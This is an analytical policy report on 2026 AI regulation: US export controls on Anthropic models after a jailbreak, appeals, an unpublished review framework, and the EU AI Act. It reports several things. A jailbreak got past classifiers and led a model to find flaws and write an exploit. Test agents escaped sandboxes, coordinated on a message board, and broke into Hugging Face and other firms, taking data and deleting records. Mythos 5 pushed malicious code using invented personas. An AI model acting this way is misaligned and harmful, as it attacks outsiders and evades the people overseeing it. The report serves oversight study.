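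The main doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user in Toronto sends a prompt to Fable 5 and gets text back, but never receives the model's weights. The Commerce Department's export bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress is considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests the bureau doesn't have that power yet.

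Commerce's best reply may be that a rival can distill a model by asking it a vast number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the bureau does not count potential access to a technology as a release of it. The bureau also does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

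It is also unclear what the controlled item was. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers could qualify if somebody needs them to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any such item.

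The restriction was much wider than the risk that Lutnick cited. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries' intelligence services, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian intelligence officer. Yet it did not stop an American criminal from using the same jailbreak. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide scope unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for fearing how foreign military intelligence might use them.

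A challenge might still have failed. A challenger relying on the statute would have had to show that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers. The bureau's three opinions on remote access would have helped, but the provision on interim controls is broader, and no court has decided whether it covers access to an AI model.

### What the jailbreak did

The letter followed a report from researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models. They had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

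On 12 June, Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the flaws were minor and already known. According to Mayer Brown, press reports described a bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attacks. The difference matters because attackers can already look up known flaws, which may have been repaired, while a model that finds unknown flaws gives them new ones to exploit.

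Nobody disputes the model's capability. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, so releasing it to the public was safe only if its safeguards worked, which makes the officials' alarm easier to understand. The dispute was over how badly the safeguards had failed and how much an attacker would gain as a result.

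Anthropic gave the same problems to other models to test how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already do. It reports that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, at least eight, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any ability shown in Amazon's report, because they could get the same results from other models.

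The comparison is weaker evidence of what else the technique might have done, because Amazon's examples were not necessarily the worst possible results. A weaker model can also look capable when testers give it code they already know contains a flaw, and Anthropic did not publish its prompts or the number of attempts each model needed. Anthropic says the technique unlocked no ability unique to Mythos 5, but it had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

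### The new classifier

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to also block some probably harmless requests, so that a jailbreak has to get through a margin of harmless tasks before it reaches dangerous ones. Anthropic says every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June unlocked only tasks within that margin or borderline tasks. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

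During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that do get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Its monitoring might also catch someone who keeps trying.

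The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, though Anthropic did not disclose how many more. The settlement thus replaced one large false positive, a worldwide ban, with many small ones. For example, if programmers sent ten million requests a day to Fable 5 and the change blocked one more harmless request in every 200, there would be 50,000 extra refusals a day.

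Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that it says could find the same vulnerabilities. If its comparison is correct, the new classifier does little to stop an attacker from finding them. The classifier would be more useful if the technique could have been extended to tasks that only the newer model can do, but Anthropic denies this. The company said it had acted "even so", and it had a practical reason to do so because the government controlled when its models could return.

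### A severity score for jailbreaks

Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, with four proposed criteria. The last column of the table applies these criteria to Amazon's technique, based on Anthropic's description of it. Anthropic did not score the technique in its announcement.

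| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes users far beyond what existing tools can do | Low, since weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little effort | Uncertain; the request was simple, but nobody reported an attack |
| Discoverability | Other people can easily obtain it | Uncertain; the exact prompts are not public |

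The result depends on how the four scores combine, which Anthropic has not specified. If they are added, a well-known, easy jailbreak that gives attackers no new ability could get a middling score. Multiplying them would bring its score close to zero, which is more sensible, because such a jailbreak does little harm however many people know about it.

A shared scale would help an appeal body, since the two sides could argue over four specific judgements instead of the word "dangerous". But capability gain has the same baseline problem as marginal risk. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would apply to, so a regulator would need to check their scores.

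### The government's account

The administration says it acted because Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic, however, said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order. Both accounts could be partly true if Amazon or the White House had contacted the company before officials explained their specific concerns.

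Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads the export bureau, answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, Kessler said the job belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another Commerce Department office, which tests advanced models. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and said it did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval.

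Skipping that review saved time, which matters if attackers are already using a jailbreak. It also removed a chance for an official from another department to ask whether older models could do the same thing. An application to export to one customer may get a wider review than an order that removes a product from the world market.

CAISI's findings would be the most useful evidence on the government's side, but only Anthropic has described them publicly. The company says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards before 12 June, its evaluation is hard to reconcile with the order. If it tested them only afterwards, it is unclear from Kessler's account which evaluation the officials had relied on. Anthropic also says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the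 weeks before the launch, so officials should already have had some results.

### False positive, justified precaution or political act?

These descriptions can overlap, since a reasonable decision can be wrong and a politically motivated one can be right.

The order was probably a false positive on marginal risk. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market throughout, although it could apparently find the same vulnerabilities, and the government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic had fixed its safeguards against one technique. But this conclusion depends heavily on Anthropic's tests. No independent laboratory appears to have published an assessment of Amazon's report, and the government may have had intelligence that it did not disclose. The government's decision to lift the controls is also weak evidence that they were unnecessary, because the safeguards had changed by then.

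The case for a precaution is strongest on the first evening. Users reach Fable 5 over the internet and Anthropic can switch it off, so the harm from either error builds up day by day. If a day of access to a dangerous Fable 5 did ten times as much harm as a day without a safe one, officials needed to be only about 9% sure that the model was dangerous to justify the precaution. They may well have been that sure, given a reported bypass of the safeguards on one of the most capable hacking models in the world.

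However, officials could have improved that estimate by trying Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5, which would probably have taken only hours. Anthropic said that same day that other models had the same capability. The justification for the controls weakened each day, yet they lasted 18 days. Officials could also have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model while it repaired the classifier, which would have kept Fable 5 available for most other work. This request might have failed if Anthropic had dismissed earlier warnings, as the administration says it did.

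People who suspect a political motive cite the administration's existing fight with Anthropic over the supply-chain designations. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the California court found the Pentagon had retaliated against the company, though the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon. Both cases concern a different department and decision, so they can show hostility but not that it caused Lutnick's letter.

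Other facts fit that explanation poorly. The complaint came from Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks. That same month, the government asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with the Pentagon, to hold back a model. Anthropic got an order while OpenAI got a request, but officials could approach OpenAI before it had released the model. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, concedes that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

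Several records could settle much of this. With Amazon's prompts, an independent laboratory could compare Fable 5 with the older models, without telling testers which was which, and see whether the technique could uncover unknown flaws. CAISI's files would show what it had tested before 5:21 pm on 12 June. Messages between Amazon, the White House, Commerce and Anthropic would show what officials asked the company to do and how it replied. Investigators could test for bias by comparing how officials handled similar jailbreak reports about other companies' models.

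Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so during the shutdown it could also have searched everything users did between 9 and 12 June for signs that anyone had misused the model with Amazon's technique. It did not mention such a search in its June announcements. Those records would have begun to expire on 9 July unless somebody preserved them, and an appeal heard in August might have come too late to use them.

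### How the order ended

The correction came through about two and a half weeks of private negotiation, without a hearing or an independent panel to examine the evidence. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's engagement had produced "significant progress" and that the company had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. He allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time and to reconsider the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

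Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline for longer than Mythos 5. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were, because they could vet a list of infrastructure companies but not the general public. The choice of organisations was still not open to challenge. According to Protect Democracy, the government published neither the list nor the selection criteria.

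When Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, Anthropic announced that it would give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks promptly, assign staff to support government testing, and provide computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued earlier work. Commerce published no finding, so outsiders still cannot tell whether it lifted the controls because the evidence had changed, because the new classifier worked, or because Anthropic had offered enough in return. The next developer placed under controls therefore cannot work out how to get them lifted.

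A formal appeal would have had an obvious weakness, because appeals against the export bureau's decisions go to Kessler, whose superior, Lutnick, had signed the letter. Anthropic did not join the only known lawsuit against the order either. When The Next Web asked about that suit, the company pointed to a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". A developer whose product is offline and that will need the same officials' goodwill for its next release has good reason to prefer negotiation, even if it expects to win in court.

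Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside, arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It also planned to ask for a preliminary order to stop enforcement while the case continued.

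Anthropic restored access eight days later, and Legion dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports the dismissal. In it, one of Legion's lawyers says the question was whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question. American courts generally decide only live disputes, with an exception for those that are likely to recur but end too quickly to be litigated. Because Legion dropped its suit, no court tested whether a short AI restriction falls within that exception. If it doesn't, the government can avoid a ruling by lifting each order before a court can decide the case.

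### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials had asked the company to release the model first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office. The NSA's classified tests were not due until August.

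OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to those partners on 26 June. Altman publicly called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, so the restriction lasted 12 days. Neither side has published test results that would show whether the delay prevented any harm. Officials could have used the time to test the model and its safeguards, and the partners could have used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Those would be benefits even if the model was safe enough to release on the first day.

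A staged release disrupts customers less than a recall. Nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6 yet, so no company in Legion's position lost a tool it relied on. OpenAI's customers waited 12 days for the new model and kept using the old one. But a recall order is easier to challenge, because it has a date, a signature and stated legal grounds. OpenAI had agreed to a request, and a company that wanted to challenge a request would first have to show a court that the government had made a decision.

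OpenAI would also have to show that its agreement was not really voluntary. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had lost two models in an evening. Kessler told the House hearing in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. This is fairly strong evidence that refusing would have hurt the company, although nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI directly.

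### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Only the tests and the threshold for covered models are classified. A White House official told reporters that the other parts being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

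Sources have described some of the framework's contents to journalists. During the 30-day review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access. Axios reported that officials from several agencies would take part. The framework does not cover models that anyone can download, although their release is the hardest to reverse. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to correct a mistake before the planned launch.

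Even the companies that took part may not know exactly what the rules are. Axios reported that officials showed them the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they have been working largely from memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". Smaller companies know even less. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners would be. Officials also largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

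Suppose officials tell a developer that its new model is covered and ask for a limited release. The developer cannot show that the model falls below the threshold because it does not know the threshold. If a rival's equally capable model went on sale without restrictions, the developer cannot compare the two decisions because it cannot see how officials assessed the rival's model. Without a copy of the procedure, it also cannot prove that the review ran late or that the wrong official made the decision. It could still argue that its model is safe in general, but that is much harder to establish than a score below a stated threshold.

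An appeal body would have the same problem. Without a written standard, it could not distinguish a mistake in applying the rule from a disagreement with the rule. Two panels could decide identical cases differently without either being clearly wrong. A member of the public who thought officials had cleared a dangerous model would be worse off than the developer, because they would have access to neither the rules nor the model.

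Keeping the tests secret prevents coaching and keeps attackers from learning which weaknesses worry the government most. These are reasons to hide the questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not the time limits, the names of the deciding officials, the kinds of ability being tested or the way to raise an objection.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, legal basis, participants and criteria for choosing trusted partners, along with records on a related cybersecurity clearinghouse. In its complaint of 1 September, it argued that "courts cannot review action they cannot identify" and that a slow answer would be of little use because officials apply the rules afresh to each new model.

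By then, no agency had produced a document or agreed to speed up its reply. The Office of the National Cyber Director had said only that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September.

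The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique. No ruling in the case appears to have become public by early December. Even a complete victory would not give a developer the threshold, the number it most needs, because Protect Democracy did not ask for it or for the classified tests.

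## Incident reports: when a model was rated too safe

Between January and July 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations in at least six incidents during security tests, although no tester had intended it. Few of these incidents strictly prove a false negative, because the models ran without the full safeguards of the public versions and the companies never planned to release some of them. But the testers kept transcripts, so investigators could work out what earlier assessments had missed and how long the mistake had gone unnoticed.

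### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of their isolated test environment and looked for the benchmark's answers by breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

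| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes testing |
| 8 July | The government clears GPT-5.6 for a broad release; agents in OpenAI's tests have regained internet access |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break in |
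| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI security alert leads the company to connect its own models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The attack began two days after the clearance, but the clearance probably did not cover this risk. Officials were deciding who could use GPT-5.6 as a product. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) never intended to release, so a review of upcoming releases would not have examined it. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Running with reduced safeguards, it reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

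The incident shows a gap in any system that reviews models only before release, because a model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. It does not show that officials were wrong to clear GPT-5.6. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber risk, one level below Critical, and later tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fit that rating.

It also casts doubt on ratings based on testing one agent at a time. The agents shared discoveries on the message board and divided up the work, which let them do far more together than any could alone. Most of the tasks they discussed there were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved.

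OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such tests, which is reassuring about the public product. But the people who ran the July response did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in late May. If someone had told the government in late May, officials would have had about six weeks to ask questions before they cleared GPT-5.6.

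After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and began requiring monitoring of the models' written reasoning in tests like these. When the most severe kind of alert goes off, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the independent evaluator.

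| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems in January |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's systems, then stopped after concluding that they were real |

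The testers had told all four models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier reports, but it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. The incidents were also so rare that a random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 94% chance of missing all six bad ones. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts, after the fact.

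Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was too generous to the models. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop also looked like luck, because the model carried on in most of the reruns. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to reasoning that favoured continuing the task.

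These findings matter more for organisations that use Mythos 5, because they do not have the filters on Fable 5 that would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, check that each task has a solution, state what is off limits, and monitor runs as they happen.

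### The British test of Mythos 5

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs over the previous few days. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

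AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier, weaker models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and later searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Less than four weeks before the incident, the US government had lifted its controls on the same model. Those controls concerned people using a jailbreak to misuse the model, whereas in the British test the model attacked outsiders on its own initiative. Officials can overestimate one danger and miss another in the same model. A successful appeal should therefore apply only to the danger that the parties argued about.

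AISI's later investigation makes the behaviour harder to dismiss as confusion about what was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in simulations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It found similar results in other companies' models.

Newer Claude models attacked less often, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved the models or because they recognise tests more often. By contrast, AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

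### How a correct rating goes stale

A rating that is correct when officials make it can be wrong a few months later. AISI's tests of hacking ability on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, show how quickly this can happen.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small and weakly defended company network. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference could be luck, but the newer version also solved a second range that no earlier model had solved, and a rating of the first version would not have covered this ability.

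AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An official who judged in July that OpenAI's best public model could not break into such a network unaided would have been right then, but the judgement would have been out of date by the autumn.

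The perfect record somewhat overstates the danger to real companies. AISI disclosed that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The testing firm Irregular, in its September evaluation *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, saw no successful attacks by that model on fully hardened targets. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different targets, but a regulator with only one of them could have reached a very different rating depending on which one it had.

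Regulators can't easily plan for this pace. AISI tracks how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have outpaced that too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In six months, the tasks would grow 1.7-fold at the first rate and 2.4-fold at the second. A regulator that had planned six-monthly reviews using the first rate would need one every three and a half months to see the same growth between reviews.

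Ratings can also become too strict over time. A model that officials restricted in April for being the first to finish "The Last Ones" would add little danger by December, when much stronger models were on sale.

Developers' own ratings need the same checks. In November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days after METR published that estimate, Anthropic declared in a securities filing, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing does not prove that METR caused the change. Outsiders can't fully check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted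 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The missing appellant

When a regulator wrongly clears a dangerous model for release, it is not obvious who would appeal, because the developer profits from the mistake and the people at risk may not know that they have already been harmed. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them.

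Rivals and business partners sometimes have the motive and the expertise to complain. Amazon's jailbreak report in June 2026 worked much like an appeal against the release of Fable 5 and led to a restriction that was probably a mistake. Any procedure for challenging a release therefore needs an independent check of the complaint.

| Remedy | Who starts it | What it could have added in 2026 | Main weakness |
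|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Developer or tester | The same facts from every company | No report until somebody notices |
| Scheduled re-rating | Regulator | An earlier second look at AISI's rule on internet access | Many false alarms, and tests wear out |
| Outside evaluators | Regulator or developer | More corrections like METR's | They depend on access and make mistakes too |
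| Whistleblowers | Employee | A warning about the agents at OpenAI in May | The employee has to see that it matters |
| Public petitions | Anyone | A formal answer for Hugging Face | Outsiders rarely have the evidence |

A deadline for incident reports would have saved little time in these cases. OpenAI went public two days after its security alert, Anthropic six days after finding its first three incidents, and AISI a week after its own alert. The long delays came before discovery. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents and about seven to find the one from January. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require companies to search for incidents, and to specify how many transcripts they must check and how.

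Scheduled re-rating happens even if no one notices an incident, but it would flag many safe models. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, retesting the cleared ones was worthwhile only if a false negative was more than 19 times as bad as a false positive.

An incident report can help the regulator decide which models to retest. Suppose a serious incident is ten times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. If a cleared model in that example has such an incident and then fails the retest, the chance that it is dangerous is about 34%, and restriction makes sense at a cost ratio as low as 1.9. This favours retesting models after incidents and major upgrades, and testing the rest on a slower routine schedule. Running the tests can be inexpensive, since a dozen attempts at the Zero Energy range cost roughly $2,000 in model usage. But a range that models always beat can't distinguish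 between them, and building a replacement may take months.

Outside evaluators are best placed to run those retests, if they can see enough. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the Claude incidents runs for at least eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period in question. In October, US agencies led by the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended independent testing of advanced models, but their guidance is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Independent evaluators are not necessarily competent, since the Claude incidents happened in an outside firm's tests and AISI had incidents of its own.

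Employees may know about a problem long before an evaluator arrives. Anthropic lets its staff share confidential information with METR for the investigation. A permanent right to share such information with a regulator would help more, because a company can choose not to invite an evaluator. That right might still not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI has not said that anyone recognised in May how serious the agents' behaviour was.

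Petitions work best if incident reports are public, because a software maintainer or a hospital could then cite them and demand a written answer. The EU gives a related role to a scientific panel of experts, which can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model.

### What withdrawal can still achieve

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop everyone's access within hours, as Anthropic did in June. The drug Makena, by contrast, stayed on sale for four years after its trial failed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research prototype and cut off its own researchers' access.

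Withdrawing a model prevents further use but does not reverse the harm it has already done. The package that Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour, but 15 systems ran it while it was up. Their owners still had to find out what the package had taken and replace any stolen credentials. The developer therefore has to preserve its logs and notify victims even after switching the model off.

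The evidence may also not justify full withdrawal. If the danger appears only without safeguards, the regulator could require the developer to restore them for every user, including trusted partners and its own testers. If a model misbehaves only when it works alone for long periods, the developer could limit those uses and leave ordinary chat available.

Withdrawing a dangerous model does less good as other models catch up. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, open-weight models trail the leading closed models on hacking by about four to seven months. If officials discover three months after release that a model is too dangerous, and an equally capable one becomes freely downloadable seven months after that release, withdrawal keeps the capability from attackers for at most four months. Those months are useful if software companies use them to fix flaws. AISI also cautions that open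 models may take longer to match the most recent jumps in ability.

If the weights are already public, officials can ask hosting sites to take down the files and cloud companies to stop running them, which makes the model less convenient for casual users. Officials can also stop the developer from publishing a stronger successor. Determined attackers will keep the copies they have downloaded, so the most useful response is to tell the owners of vulnerable systems what the model can do and give them early access to better models, so they can find and fix the flaws it could exploit.

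## How a classification can be contested under the EU AI Act

The American review of 2026 has an unpublished standard and no known procedure for objecting. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out both a standard and a procedure. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and applies its strictest rules to models with "systemic risk". A developer, which the Act calls a provider, can dispute this classification before the European Commission and then in court.

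### Duties instead of a ban

A systemic-risk classification does not stop a provider from releasing a model. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, the provider of a model with this classification must test it for weaknesses, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. If the model is open-source, the provider also loses an exemption from some documentation duties.

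A wrong classification therefore costs a provider much less than a ban would. Suppose these duties cost €5 million if the model is safe and prevent €5 billion of harm if it is dangerous. By the earlier formula, imposing them makes sense once the probability of danger exceeds 0.1%. If the classification instead kept the model off the market, at a cost of €500 million, the threshold would be about 9%.

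### From the presumption to a decision

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capability or impact.

| Step | Who acts | What matters | Time limit |
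|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Provider | Whether training has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks |
| Rebuttal | Provider | Whether the model really presents systemic risk | Sent with the notification |
| Decision on the rebuttal | Commission | Whether the arguments are strong enough | None stated |
| Designation | Commission | Equivalent capability or impact, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII | None stated |
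| Request for reassessment | Provider | New reasons since the designation | No earlier than six months after it |
| Court challenge | Provider | Whether the decision was lawful | Two months to sue |

A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting from the day the model crosses the training compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run, since they have to plan their computing power in advance. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission about a model it has not yet trained.

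### What a rebuttal has to show

A provider can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. If it disputes the presumption about the model's capabilities, the guidelines require its arguments to "manifestly" call that presumption into question. The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52, and the guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could eventually adopt an easier test.

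Under the guidelines, providers can try to show that a model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Suppose a company spends 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations on a model that translates well between 200 languages but scores far below the leading models in coding, biology and hacking. The company should submit those scores, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. It will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so this company would have an easier case than one that had used 10²⁶ operations.

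A model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and the European Commission expects that level to change as capabilities grow. This resembles a marginal risk test with the leading models as the baseline. A new model could escape classification because its rivals had become more capable, even if it could do as much harm as a model classified two years earlier.

Safeguards are not grounds for a rebuttal. A provider that had just fixed a jailbreak, as Anthropic did in June 2026, would still have to comply with the extra duties, though the fix would help it do so. This rule is sensible when the main consequence of classification is a duty to manage risk, because a provider could otherwise use its safeguards to escape the duty and then drop them.

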